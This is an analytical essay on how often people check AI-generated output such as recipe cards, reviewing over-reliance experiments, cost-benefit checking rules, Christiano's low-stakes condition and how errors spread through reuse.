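The most useful estimate of how often people check routine documents is about 35% to 70%, counting a check only if the person evaluates the output. The true rate is probably in the lower half of that range, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. They probably compare the output with an outside source even less often. None of these surveys or records measures how often people check AI-written menus or recipes, so applying the range to a canteen assumes that its manager checks about as often as other workers do.

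This uncertainty matters more when checks find a larger share of the errors. Suppose 5% of the canteen's recipe cards are wrong and a check finds half of the errors. Raising the checking rate from 35% to 70% would lower the slip-through rate from 4.1% to 3.3%. If a check found 90% of the errors, the same increase would lower it from 3.4% to 1.9%.

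## Experiments on whether people notice AI errors

Experiments can measure how many errors people miss when they check AI answers, which surveys and usage records can't. In the standard design, researchers give one group questions with an AI system's answers, some of which they have deliberately made wrong. A comparison group answers the same questions without the AI's answers. If 50% of people get a question right alone and only 30% do after seeing a wrong AI answer, the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Without the comparison group, researchers would attribute to the AI mistakes that people would have made anyway.

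Many studies report only the share of wrong answers that people accept. When checking is optional, that share is 1 − k × d, where k is how often people check and d is how often a check finds the error, so neither rate can be worked out from the share alone. If participants accept 80% of wrong answers, they may all be checking and finding one error in five, or only one in five may be checking and finding every error.

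*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments relevant to the chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff. It distinguishes between suspecting an answer, checking it against another source and letting it affect a decision. Nearly every study measured whether answers affected decisions, but few measured suspicion or checking directly.

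### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny instead of thinking the problem through. They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

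In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory tried seven such puzzles; 121 worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Participants who could use the chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

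The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only people who opened it, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

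Shaw and Nave report an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.81, which is conventionally considered large. But this compares a chatbot that gives correct answers with one that gives wrong answers, so it combines the benefit of the former with the harm of the latter. The harm alone, a drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, is about 0.3 on the same scale.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65%), and their confidence didn't reliably fall as they received more wrong answers. Those who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

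Participants in this experiment could check an answer only by solving the puzzle themselves. The results therefore can't distinguish people who followed a wrong answer without checking it from people who tried the puzzle and reached the same tempting answer.

### Questions with a web search one click away

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. A button below opened a web search, and a browser extension logged every page that participants visited.

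On any one question, about 62% of participants opened at least one other page. Most either always checked or never did, with 82 people opening an ordinary web page for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong, as one would expect, since the researchers had hidden the errors by giving right and wrong answers a similar structure and working links. People checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, and less when they trusted chatbots in general.

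Participants who opened more web pages were not more accurate, even on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This is probably in large part because the researchers picked wrong answers that also appear in common search results. One question was which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, from a more famous 2006 study. Someone who searched could easily find a page that gave the chatbot's answer. Checking a menu against the label on a tub of curry paste should work much better, because the label is the authority on what the tub contains.

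The experiment mainly tested a warm conversational style. It randomly assigned some participants a chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as with the neutral chatbot. But this is weak evidence that warmth makes errors in particular harder to notice. The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much, and that increase only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people agree more. Warmth also did not significantly lower participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer chose another wrong option.

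Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

Two experiments in the review by Blanchard and colleagues had similar results. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study of car purchases, people using AI search reported a more satisfying experience even when they made less accurate decisions. In Kim and colleagues' study of medical questions, as Yazan and colleagues summarise it, participants with an AI tool looked things up less often and did worse than those without one. Searching the web helped, but not enough to make up the difference.

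### Physicians with an AI assistant

Professionals should notice more errors than most volunteers because they know more about their subject. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes rather than planted errors. Overall, the assistant raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

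In 48 decisions, a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these (35%). The researchers had asked them to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, so few can have skipped the check altogether, and most of the 17 were failures to notice CORA's error.

The sources seem to have misled the physicians. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers didn't assign sources at random, so the errors with apparent support may also have been more plausible in themselves.

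NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes another trial, which did plant errors. After a 20-hour course on AI, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT, and about 70% consulted it. Despite their training, those who received advice with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free advice. Every physician had access to some version of ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show how physicians given flawed advice would have done alone.

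### Less checking of reliable tools

Older research on automation suggests that people check less as a tool becomes more reliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed the problem to limited attention, saying that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. Someone juggling many tasks has good reason to leave alone whatever seems to be working.

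To test this with chatbots, researchers would give groups tools with different error rates and compare how often each group checked. None of the experiments above did this. They do suggest that people can accept mistakes even from an unreliable tool, since Shaw and Nave's participants followed four in five of the wrong answers from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. But nobody told those participants which answers were wrong, so they may have believed the chatbot was reliable.

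In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave told some participants after each puzzle whether their answer was right and paid them for right answers. These participants followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80.0% for those without feedback or pay. This fits the idea that people adjust to the reliability they observe. The participants given feedback and pay also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious.

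If people judge an AI by the reliability they observe, hidden errors are a particular problem because they don't affect that judgment. A canteen manager who hears about every bland soup but never about a wrong potassium figure may come to think the chatbot is bad at soup recipes but good at potassium figures.

### Rare errors

Researchers who study people watching screens for occasional signals have long argued that people miss rare signals more often than common ones. If the same is true of people reading text, they would have a lower detection rate, d, when errors are rare, even if they went on checking everything. Many AI experiments make half of the answers wrong, while a useful recipe tool might be wrong on one card in twenty, so these experiments would overstate the share of errors a cook would notice.

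*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%), and only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The table compares this trial with the other experiments.

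| Experiment | AI answers that were wrong | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (Shaw and Nave, first experiment) | About 50% | Following a wrong answer after opening the chat | 80% |
| Puzzles with feedback and pay (Shaw and Nave, third experiment) | About 50% | Following a wrong answer after opening the chat | 58% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | About 12% | Giving up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 35% |
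| Lung pathology (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*) | 2.3% | Harm from adopting a wrong prediction | 10% |

The failure rate falls as errors become rarer, the opposite of what the older research predicts. But the people further down the table are also more expert, and the stricter definitions of failure count fewer cases. The pathologists had the tissue in front of them and knew how to diagnose it without help. A fair test would change only how many answers are wrong, with the same people and task, and none of these experiments did that.

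### The effort of checking

There is better evidence that people check less when checking is laborious. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treated checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. People relied less on the AI when checking its advice took less mental effort than solving the problem themselves. Explanations reduced blind acceptance only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile.

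A review by Blanchard and colleagues found a similar pattern. Citations and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without giving the reader anything to compare it with. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians became less accurate when an AI gave them systematically biased advice, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

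In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, which should have made checking harder. But this group followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for participants with unlimited time, which is not a reliable difference. The time limit may have been a poor test, because it also reduced how often people followed right answers (from 80.3% to 67.4%), and some may have run out of time.

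Making answers easy to check also doesn't ensure that people catch errors. Yazan and colleagues put a search button next to every answer, but almost a third of their participants never opened an ordinary web page. The dermatologists had the sources on screen, but some read them as supporting a wrong answer.

A canteen manager would probably check less often for some of the most harmful errors, because those checks take more effort. Reading the label on the curry paste takes a few seconds. Checking a potassium figure takes longer than asking the chatbot for the menu did, because the manager has to look up every ingredient, multiply by the quantity and add up the results.

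### Pay and stakes

People might catch more errors when they have something to lose from a mistake. Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to testing this. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and also got feedback on every puzzle. Because the same participants received both pay and feedback, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop in how often people followed the AI's wrong answers.

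Some of the improvement was unrelated to the chatbot. Each participant also solved one puzzle without it, and accuracy was 64.2% in the group with pay and feedback and 42.4% in the other. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 45.5% in the group with pay and feedback and 30.7% in the other. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with pay and feedback and about 12 without.

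Paying people for right answers doesn't change the harm a mistake would do. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of the AI's answers, for example by comparing medical advice with something less risky. Researchers therefore don't know whether people check a menu's allergen marks more carefully than its seasoning. Even the medical experiments used written cases or test questions, so physicians who accepted wrong answers didn't harm any patients.

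The groups without bonuses or feedback may better reflect low-stakes use. An office worker who sends out an AI-drafted memo usually earns nothing extra for finding a mistake in it, and may never learn that it contained one.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject AI answers that are right. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, a physician was wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions. The physicians failed to adopt CORA's answer in 61 of them (36%), almost the same rate at which they gave up right answers for wrong ones. But because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong, the physicians ended up with more wrong answers from rejecting good advice (61) than from accepting bad advice (17).

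Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues were poor judges of when to be suspicious of the chatbot's answers. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. As *AI Consilium* recounts, access did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly when it worked alone. This may be partly because the physicians rejected good suggestions, but they may also have asked GPT-4 less useful questions than the researchers did.

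In a kitchen, rejecting correct advice usually does little harm. A cook who distrusts a correct quantity of rice and cooks more will waste some of it. Ignoring a correct allergen mark because the last one was wrong can be more serious.

### From test questions to recipes

These experiments differ from cooking, so they could overstate or understate how often cooks miss errors. Researchers often choose wrong answers that are hard to spot, such as the tempting solution to a puzzle or a popular mistake from the web. Many recipe errors are easier to spot. A cook without a smoker will easily notice a problem with the instruction "smoke the mackerel". A cook who misses a wrong cooking time may still notice that the chicken is pink, while someone answering test questions gets no second chance to catch an error.

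On the other hand, participants know that they are in a study, and they have to decide on an answer to each question. A cook has to get lunch out by noon, and nothing on a recipe card prompts the cook to check whether it is correct. The experiments also last minutes or hours, while a cook may use the same chatbot every day for months, which gives much more time for checking to lapse.

Whether a cook notices an error will depend on which part of the menu is wrong. An experienced cook can check cooking times and quantities against their own knowledge, as the dermatologists could when they kept their right answer about two times in three. For a potassium figure, the cook has no such knowledge and no first answer of their own to keep. Even the puzzle solvers had a better chance, because they could in principle work out the solution from what was on the screen.

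In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, Yazan and colleagues, and Chanda and colleagues, the AI gave a wrong answer to a question in front of the participant. The curry menu instead omits the crustacean mark, so readers have no wrong statement to doubt. To measure how often people notice such omissions, researchers could give kitchen staff a stack of recipe cards with the ingredients at hand, leave an allergen off a few cards, and count how many labels the staff read and how many omissions they find.

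## When skipping the check is reasonable

Even a check that finds errors may not be worth the time it takes. Reading a recipe card takes the head cook a few minutes, and most cards are right, so the reading is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify those minutes.

### The checking rule

If an error that gets through causes an average loss of L, each check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, where p is again the error rate and d the detection rate. A check that costs c is therefore worth making when

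p × d × L > c

For example, if 5% of outputs are wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and each missed error costs £100, then a check saves £2.50 on average. Skipping it is reasonable if it would take more than £2.50 of staff time.

Correcting an error also takes resources, so L should be the loss avoided minus the value of those resources. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a similar expression for workers who hand tasks to AI. They subtract the effort of redoing a task after finding an error, and account for the chance that the worker's version is also wrong.

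The statistician W. Edwards Deming described a version of this rule for factories in *Out of the Crisis*. He assumed that inspection finds every faulty part, so d is 1 and inspection pays when p is greater than c ÷ L. If every part is equally likely to be faulty, the factory should inspect either all of them or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of his examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and repairing a television with a faulty one cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty. Only 0.015% were, so testing all 60 circuits in each television wasted almost $18. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

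Deming also assumed that a final test would catch any faulty product before it left the factory, so the worst outcome was a repair bill. A canteen has no such test for allergens, so the first person to discover an error may be the diner who eats the curry. Papadakis, who analysed several manufacturing cases, adds that the rule requires a stable process that staff monitor continuously. A chatbot's error rate may change when its developer updates the model or the manager asks for an unfamiliar cuisine. Someone therefore has to keep checking a few outputs, even when checking all of them wouldn't be worthwhile.

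### The canteen's recipe cards

The numbers in this example are invented. In the canteen, 4% of recipe cards are wrong, and the errors are of three types.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Cost of one error | Contribution to the mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some wasted food | 90% | £20 | £18 |
| A spoilt lunch | 9% | £300 | £27 |
| An undeclared allergen | 1% | £50,000 | £500 |

The £50,000 is an expected cost. Most undeclared allergens harm nobody, because no diner with that allergy eats the dish, but a few could kill someone. The last column adds up to a mean loss of £545 per error.

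A full check of a card costs £6 and finds 70% of errors of every type. It saves an average of 0.04 × 0.7 × £545 = £15.26 per card, so it is worth doing. But almost all of the saving comes from catching allergen errors. Without those errors, the check would save only 0.04 × 0.7 × £45 = £1.26, much less than it costs.

The cook could instead check only the allergens, by comparing the marks on the card with the ingredient labels. This costs £1 and finds 90% of allergen errors, so it saves 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.9 × £50,000 = £18 per card. The net gain is £17 per card, compared with £9.26 for the full check, even though the allergen check ignores 99% of the errors. Adding a full check afterwards would save only about another £2.66, which is less than the check costs.

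These results depend heavily on the assumed £50,000 cost of an undeclared allergen, which is also the hardest number to estimate. The full check breaks even if that cost is about £16,900, and the allergen check breaks even at about £2,800. The case for the allergen check is much stronger because it would still save money if the true cost were £5,000, a tenth of the assumed figure.

The full check might also do worse in practice than it does here. A cook who reads a card from top to bottom could find 70% of the wrong quantities but only 20% of the missing allergens, which are hidden errors. The full check would then save £5.26 per card, less than the £6 it costs.

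### How long to check, and which outputs

People can also choose how long to spend on a check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who keeps looking for an error until another minute of looking would save less than a minute on average. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with it later takes 600. Checking then saves time on average only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of outputs are wrong.

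Under the same assumptions, the worker should spend about eight minutes checking each output if 4% are wrong and about four minutes if 2% are wrong. In both cases, 0.85% of outputs still contain an error after the check. A better AI system therefore saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the number of uncaught errors until its error rate falls below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that level, the worker would need to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

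Because error rates differ between tasks, it also helps to know which outputs to check. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge with spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but 80% of the bridge's length is the long, weak span. Users similarly run into an AI system's weak areas more often than a simple average across areas would suggest. If they know where those areas are, they can use the system outside them, even when relying on it for everything would be too risky.

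The canteen's 4% error rate might combine a 1% rate for familiar dishes with a 31% rate for an unfamiliar cuisine, which a tenth of the cards cover. Leaving allergens aside, a full check of an unfamiliar dish would then cost £6 and save £9.77, although the same check on an average card would cost more than it saved.

A confidence rating is a good reason to skip a check only if somebody has tested it on the same kind of work. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of financial document work, aiming to leave no more than 1% of the output wrong after review. Reviewers had to check everything from tools that gave no confidence ratings. When the tools cited sources and rated their own confidence, reviewers could check the least confident answers first and stop after about 49% of the output. This kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups, but the ratings were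 almost useless for summaries of real company filings.

### Why a better chatbot can let more errors through

After a switch to a better chatbot, reassured staff may check fewer cards or check every card less carefully. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2% but the share of errors staff catch falls from 70% to 20%, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 1.2% to 1.6%.

In Lijo's model, this can't happen to a worker who knows the error rate and takes into account all the harm each error causes. It can happen if the worker overestimates the AI's accuracy or has too little reason to care about its errors.

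There is some evidence that people make less effort when they use a better AI system. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them assess résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and critical.

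Lijo tested the effect of a false belief about the error rate on an AI reviewer. When its instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the correct rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the correct rate. People may respond less sharply, since the reviewer was a single model and its prompt spelled out the costs.

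It is also difficult to pay people enough to keep checking a very accurate system. Suppose a canteen pays a cook a bonus for every correct card. When 4% of cards are wrong, a check that finds 70% of errors raises the chance of a correct card by 2.8 percentage points. To make £6 of effort worthwhile, the bonus would have to be about £214 per card. At an error rate of 2%, it would have to be about £429. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this kind of payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Under more complicated schemes that depend only on accuracy, the necessary payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

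Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call a similar result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation might rationally choose a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged. These models assume that workers weigh only their pay against their effort. A cook who would be horrified to harm a diner would need a much smaller bonus than they predict to read a label, but probably not to check the stock order for a surplus onion.

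More accurate systems may also lead people to produce more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to develop. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

### The case for not checking

Checking can use up most of the time that AI saves. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. But as Lijo points out, the GDPval paper puts GPT-5's speedup at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Even if GPT-5 never made a mistake, reviewing every output would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

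People also make errors when they work without AI. A tired cook can forget an allergen or write down the wrong quantity of rice, so it would be unfair to blame the chatbot for every mistake on its cards. Lijo counts only the errors beyond those people would have made unaided. If an AI system saves 18 minutes per task and adds three errors per 100 tasks, it is worthwhile as long as each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. If it adds no errors, using it without checking is better than doing the work by hand. Checkers can also introduce errors by rejecting correct answers, as the dermatologists often did in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

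Many errors are also easy to fix. Reviewing every soup recipe for blandness might take longer than adding salt when diners complain. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports the researcher Moehring's suggestion that organisations fully automate decisions on which the AI is highly confident and have people focus on harder ones.

Most of the canteen's AI output can reasonably go unchecked. Nobody needs to verify the seasoning, the order of the dishes or the wording of the menu, and a full check would cost more than it saved, even for the £300 errors.

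### Losses that justify a check

Comparing AI with human work helps a manager decide whether to use a chatbot, but not whether to check its output. If the cook's own cards had the same errors, the £1 allergen check would save £18 on each of those cards too.

The comparison also doesn't always favour AI. Huang and colleagues examined one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, counting a case as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts'. The clinician got 44.7% of cases right alone and 39.5% with AI, while taking about a third less time. The AI alone got 36.8% right. Results from one clinician can't represent the whole profession, but in this study the time saved came with more errors, even though a person was looking at the output.

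Experience is a poor guide to rare, large losses. In the invented example, one card in 2,500 has an undeclared allergen. A canteen that uses 200 new cards a season would get one about every 12 seasons, and most of these cards would harm nobody. A manager who never checks could go ten years without an incident and reasonably conclude that errors cost about £45 each. The manager would then skip the label check as a waste of time, even though it prevents most of the expected loss.

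An error can be repaired easily only if somebody notices it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, assume that the cost of verifying an output rises with the time it takes for the truth to become known, which may be milliseconds for faulty code and years for an investment. Experience lowers the cost by helping an expert anticipate the result, but experienced people also charge more for their time. This is an assumption, not an estimate from data, but it fits the potassium figures. The cook can taste the soup today, while a patient who eats slightly too much potassium may not find out until the next blood test, and may then blame something else. Checking the figure earlier would take a dietitian, whose time costs more than a cook's.

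The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss. The manager pays for the staff's time, but the diner has the allergic reaction. If the manager expects to bear a twentieth of the £50,000, through compensation or lost business, the allergen check saves the manager £0.90 and costs £1. Skipping it is then rational for the manager, although it adds £18 per card to the expected loss for everyone together. Huang and colleagues show that, because of the same conflict, AI can make a worker's output less valuable to an employer even if the worker judges the AI correctly. In their model, a more capable AI can lead a worker who is poor at checking to hand over tasks that the employer would prefer the worker to do.

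*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models company owners who choose how much AI to install and how much to spend on verifying it. In some conditions, they buy more verification than is best for society, partly because of its effect on wages. But moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare in the model, even when adding verification without changing AI capacity wouldn't.

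Checking can take much less time if one person does it for everyone. If each of the canteen's 200 diners spent a minute checking the curry's ingredients, that would take more than three hours in total, while the cook could read the labels once. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written university course materials, favours having a named tutor check them before release, especially in large courses, where the cost per student is lowest. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that every reader of a scientific paper has to verify it again if the author hasn't made the argument easy to follow. A check that is too much work for any one reader may therefore be worth doing once, before the document goes out.

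### Christiano's low-stakes condition

AI researcher Paul Christiano defines low stakes more strictly in his post *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if a small number of decisions never matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

He uses this condition to separate the problem of finding a good objective to train an AI system on from the problem of making sure the system never fails badly. If single decisions matter little, developers can let the system make mistakes, retrain it on them and accept the losses in the meantime, so they don't have to predict every difficult case in advance.

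In Christiano's mathematical version of the condition, ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected outcome, T is the number of decisions, and k is the delay before the system can learn from a decision (unrelated to the checking rate). The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the loss per decision shrinks over time. For example, suppose a bad menu costs at most £20 and five menus are served before the chatbot learns from a mistake. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on the total loss after 100 menus is 20 × 5 × √100 = £1,000, or £10 per menu. After 10,000 menus it is £10,000, or £1 per menu. If one menu could cost £50,000, the limit after 10,000 menus would be £25 million, or £2,500 per menu, which gives the diners little protection.

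The argument depends on noticing and correcting errors. Christiano first assumes that developers can measure exactly how good each decision was. He then acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since the effects of some decisions take years to appear, and settles for judging decisions by their expected results. The mathematical guarantee also applies only to learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though he expects something similar to hold in practice.

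He warns that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes, because things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. For example, if each month's menus contained slightly more salt than the last, no single lunch would matter much, and diners might get used to the taste.

For taste, a kitchen comes close to meeting the condition. Diners react to a bland soup within minutes, and the kitchen can improve the next batch. But the canteen manager can change the prompt or drop the recipe but can't retrain the chatbot, which may go on giving the bland recipe to other kitchens. Potassium figures don't meet the condition, because an error may go unnoticed for months or forever. Decisions about allergens don't meet it even with immediate feedback, because a single one can do too much harm.

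Offices vary in the same way. A clumsy sentence in an internal memo meets the condition, because a colleague can ask what it means. The Australian department could at least replace Deloitte's report, although this took three months. West Midlands Police had less opportunity to correct its error, because Aston Villa had already played the match without the visiting fans when members of Parliament asked about the invented match.

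## How one error spreads

The harm from an error depends partly on how many people act on it. If someone puts a recipe card with a wrong quantity in a shared folder, it can spoil lunch in forty kitchens instead of one.

### Errors in a series of steps

Suppose a canteen's menu passes through ten steps between the first prompt and the served meal, and each step introduces an error into 2% of menus. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects anything, about 18% of final menus (1 − 0.98¹⁰) contain at least one error, even though someone auditing any single step would find it 98% reliable.

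If the steps are not independent, the share is usually lower. An unfamiliar cuisine might cause errors at every step, so that most of the errors fall on the same few menus. In the extreme case, all ten steps go wrong on the same 2% of menus. The share can't exceed 20%, so 18% is close to the worst case.

People at later steps can also correct errors. If the person at each step corrects half of the wrong menus and then introduces an error into 2% of the right ones, the share of wrong menus levels off at about 4% as steps are added. If only the person at the last step makes corrections, and corrects half of the wrong menus, about 9% of all menus are still wrong.

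Which of these figures applies depends on whether people can see the error. The cook will correct a recipe that needs a smoker the kitchen doesn't have, so the share of visible errors may stay near 4%. Nobody between the chatbot and the diner is likely to correct a wrong potassium value, so the share of hidden errors can rise towards 18%.

Scientific publishing provides some of the best evidence on how often later steps repair AI errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for nonexistent titles among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Even before chatbots became common, some references matched no known work because of typing mistakes or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August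 continued.

Moderators and journal editors both had a chance to remove the nonexistent references. On arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, an estimated 78.8% of them got past the moderators. Among 2,241 papers from bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the nonexistent references in the first versions were still there after publication.

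These steps therefore removed about 21% and 15% of the errors, much less than the half assumed for the canteen. Checking references isn't the main purpose of either step. The moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, and they probably rejected many of these papers for other faults. *GhostCite* (2026), another study of invented references, argues that reviewers are already too busy to verify the 30 to 50 references in a typical paper.

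### Copying one recipe card

Suppose a catering company runs 40 canteens, and 5% of the recipe cards its chatbot writes are wrong. If every canteen generates its own card for green curry, an average of two of the 40 will have a wrong card. If head office generates one card and sends it to all of them, the average is still two, but there is a 95% chance that no canteen has a wrong card and a 5% chance that all 40 do.

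For some errors, it makes little difference whether they happen together, since 40 spoilt lunches in one week cost about as much as 40 spread over a year. It matters more when the canteens all need the same remedy at once. A canteen that runs out of rice can usually borrow some from another, but it can't if all 40 ordered too little.

Head office can also check a shared card just once on behalf of every kitchen, and 40 cooks might then notice a mistake. If each has a 10% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 99%. If the error is hidden and each cook has only a 0.1% chance of noticing it, that chance falls to about 4%.

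Even a visible error may stay in use if the cook who notices it doesn't tell head office. Cooks are used to adjusting recipes, so one who sees that the card calls for too much salt may just add less. The other 39 kitchens will then keep using the incorrect card.

### Reuse in later documents

An error can travel further when people use one document to write the next. Suppose three later documents draw on each wrong document, and their writers catch the error half of the time. Each wrong document then leads to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new ones on average. Starting from one wrong document, the tenth generation contains about 58 on average.

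If the writers catch 70% of the errors, each wrong record leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new ones, and the error gradually dies out. On average, it affects 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 documents, counting the first. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to work out whether an infection will spread.

| Share of uses in which the writer catches the error | New wrong documents per wrong document | Average total, counting the first |
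|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | Keeps growing |
| 60% | 1.2 | Keeps growing |
| 70% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 |

If each record is used three times, the error dies out only if writers catch it in more than two thirds of those uses. If each record is used ten times, they have to catch it in more than 90%. A company's standard supplier list therefore needs much more careful checking than a memo that nobody will open again.

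These are averages, and a single error may spread more or less than this. If writers catch errors half of the time and independently of each other, the chance that all three catch the first error and it spreads no further is 12.5%. The chance that the chain eventually dies out is about 24%, even though such errors multiply on average.

The calculation also assumes that writers who catch an error leave the original uncorrected. If one of them corrects it, nobody who uses the original later will inherit the mistake, so one writer who reports an error can do more good than several who silently avoid it.

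### The article that nobody wrote

Ben Williamson, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found papers citing a nonexistent article under his name. The reference credits "Education Governance and Datafication" to him and Nelli Piattoeva. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) summarises his attempt to trace the reference through Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. He later told The Observer that the article had acquired a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

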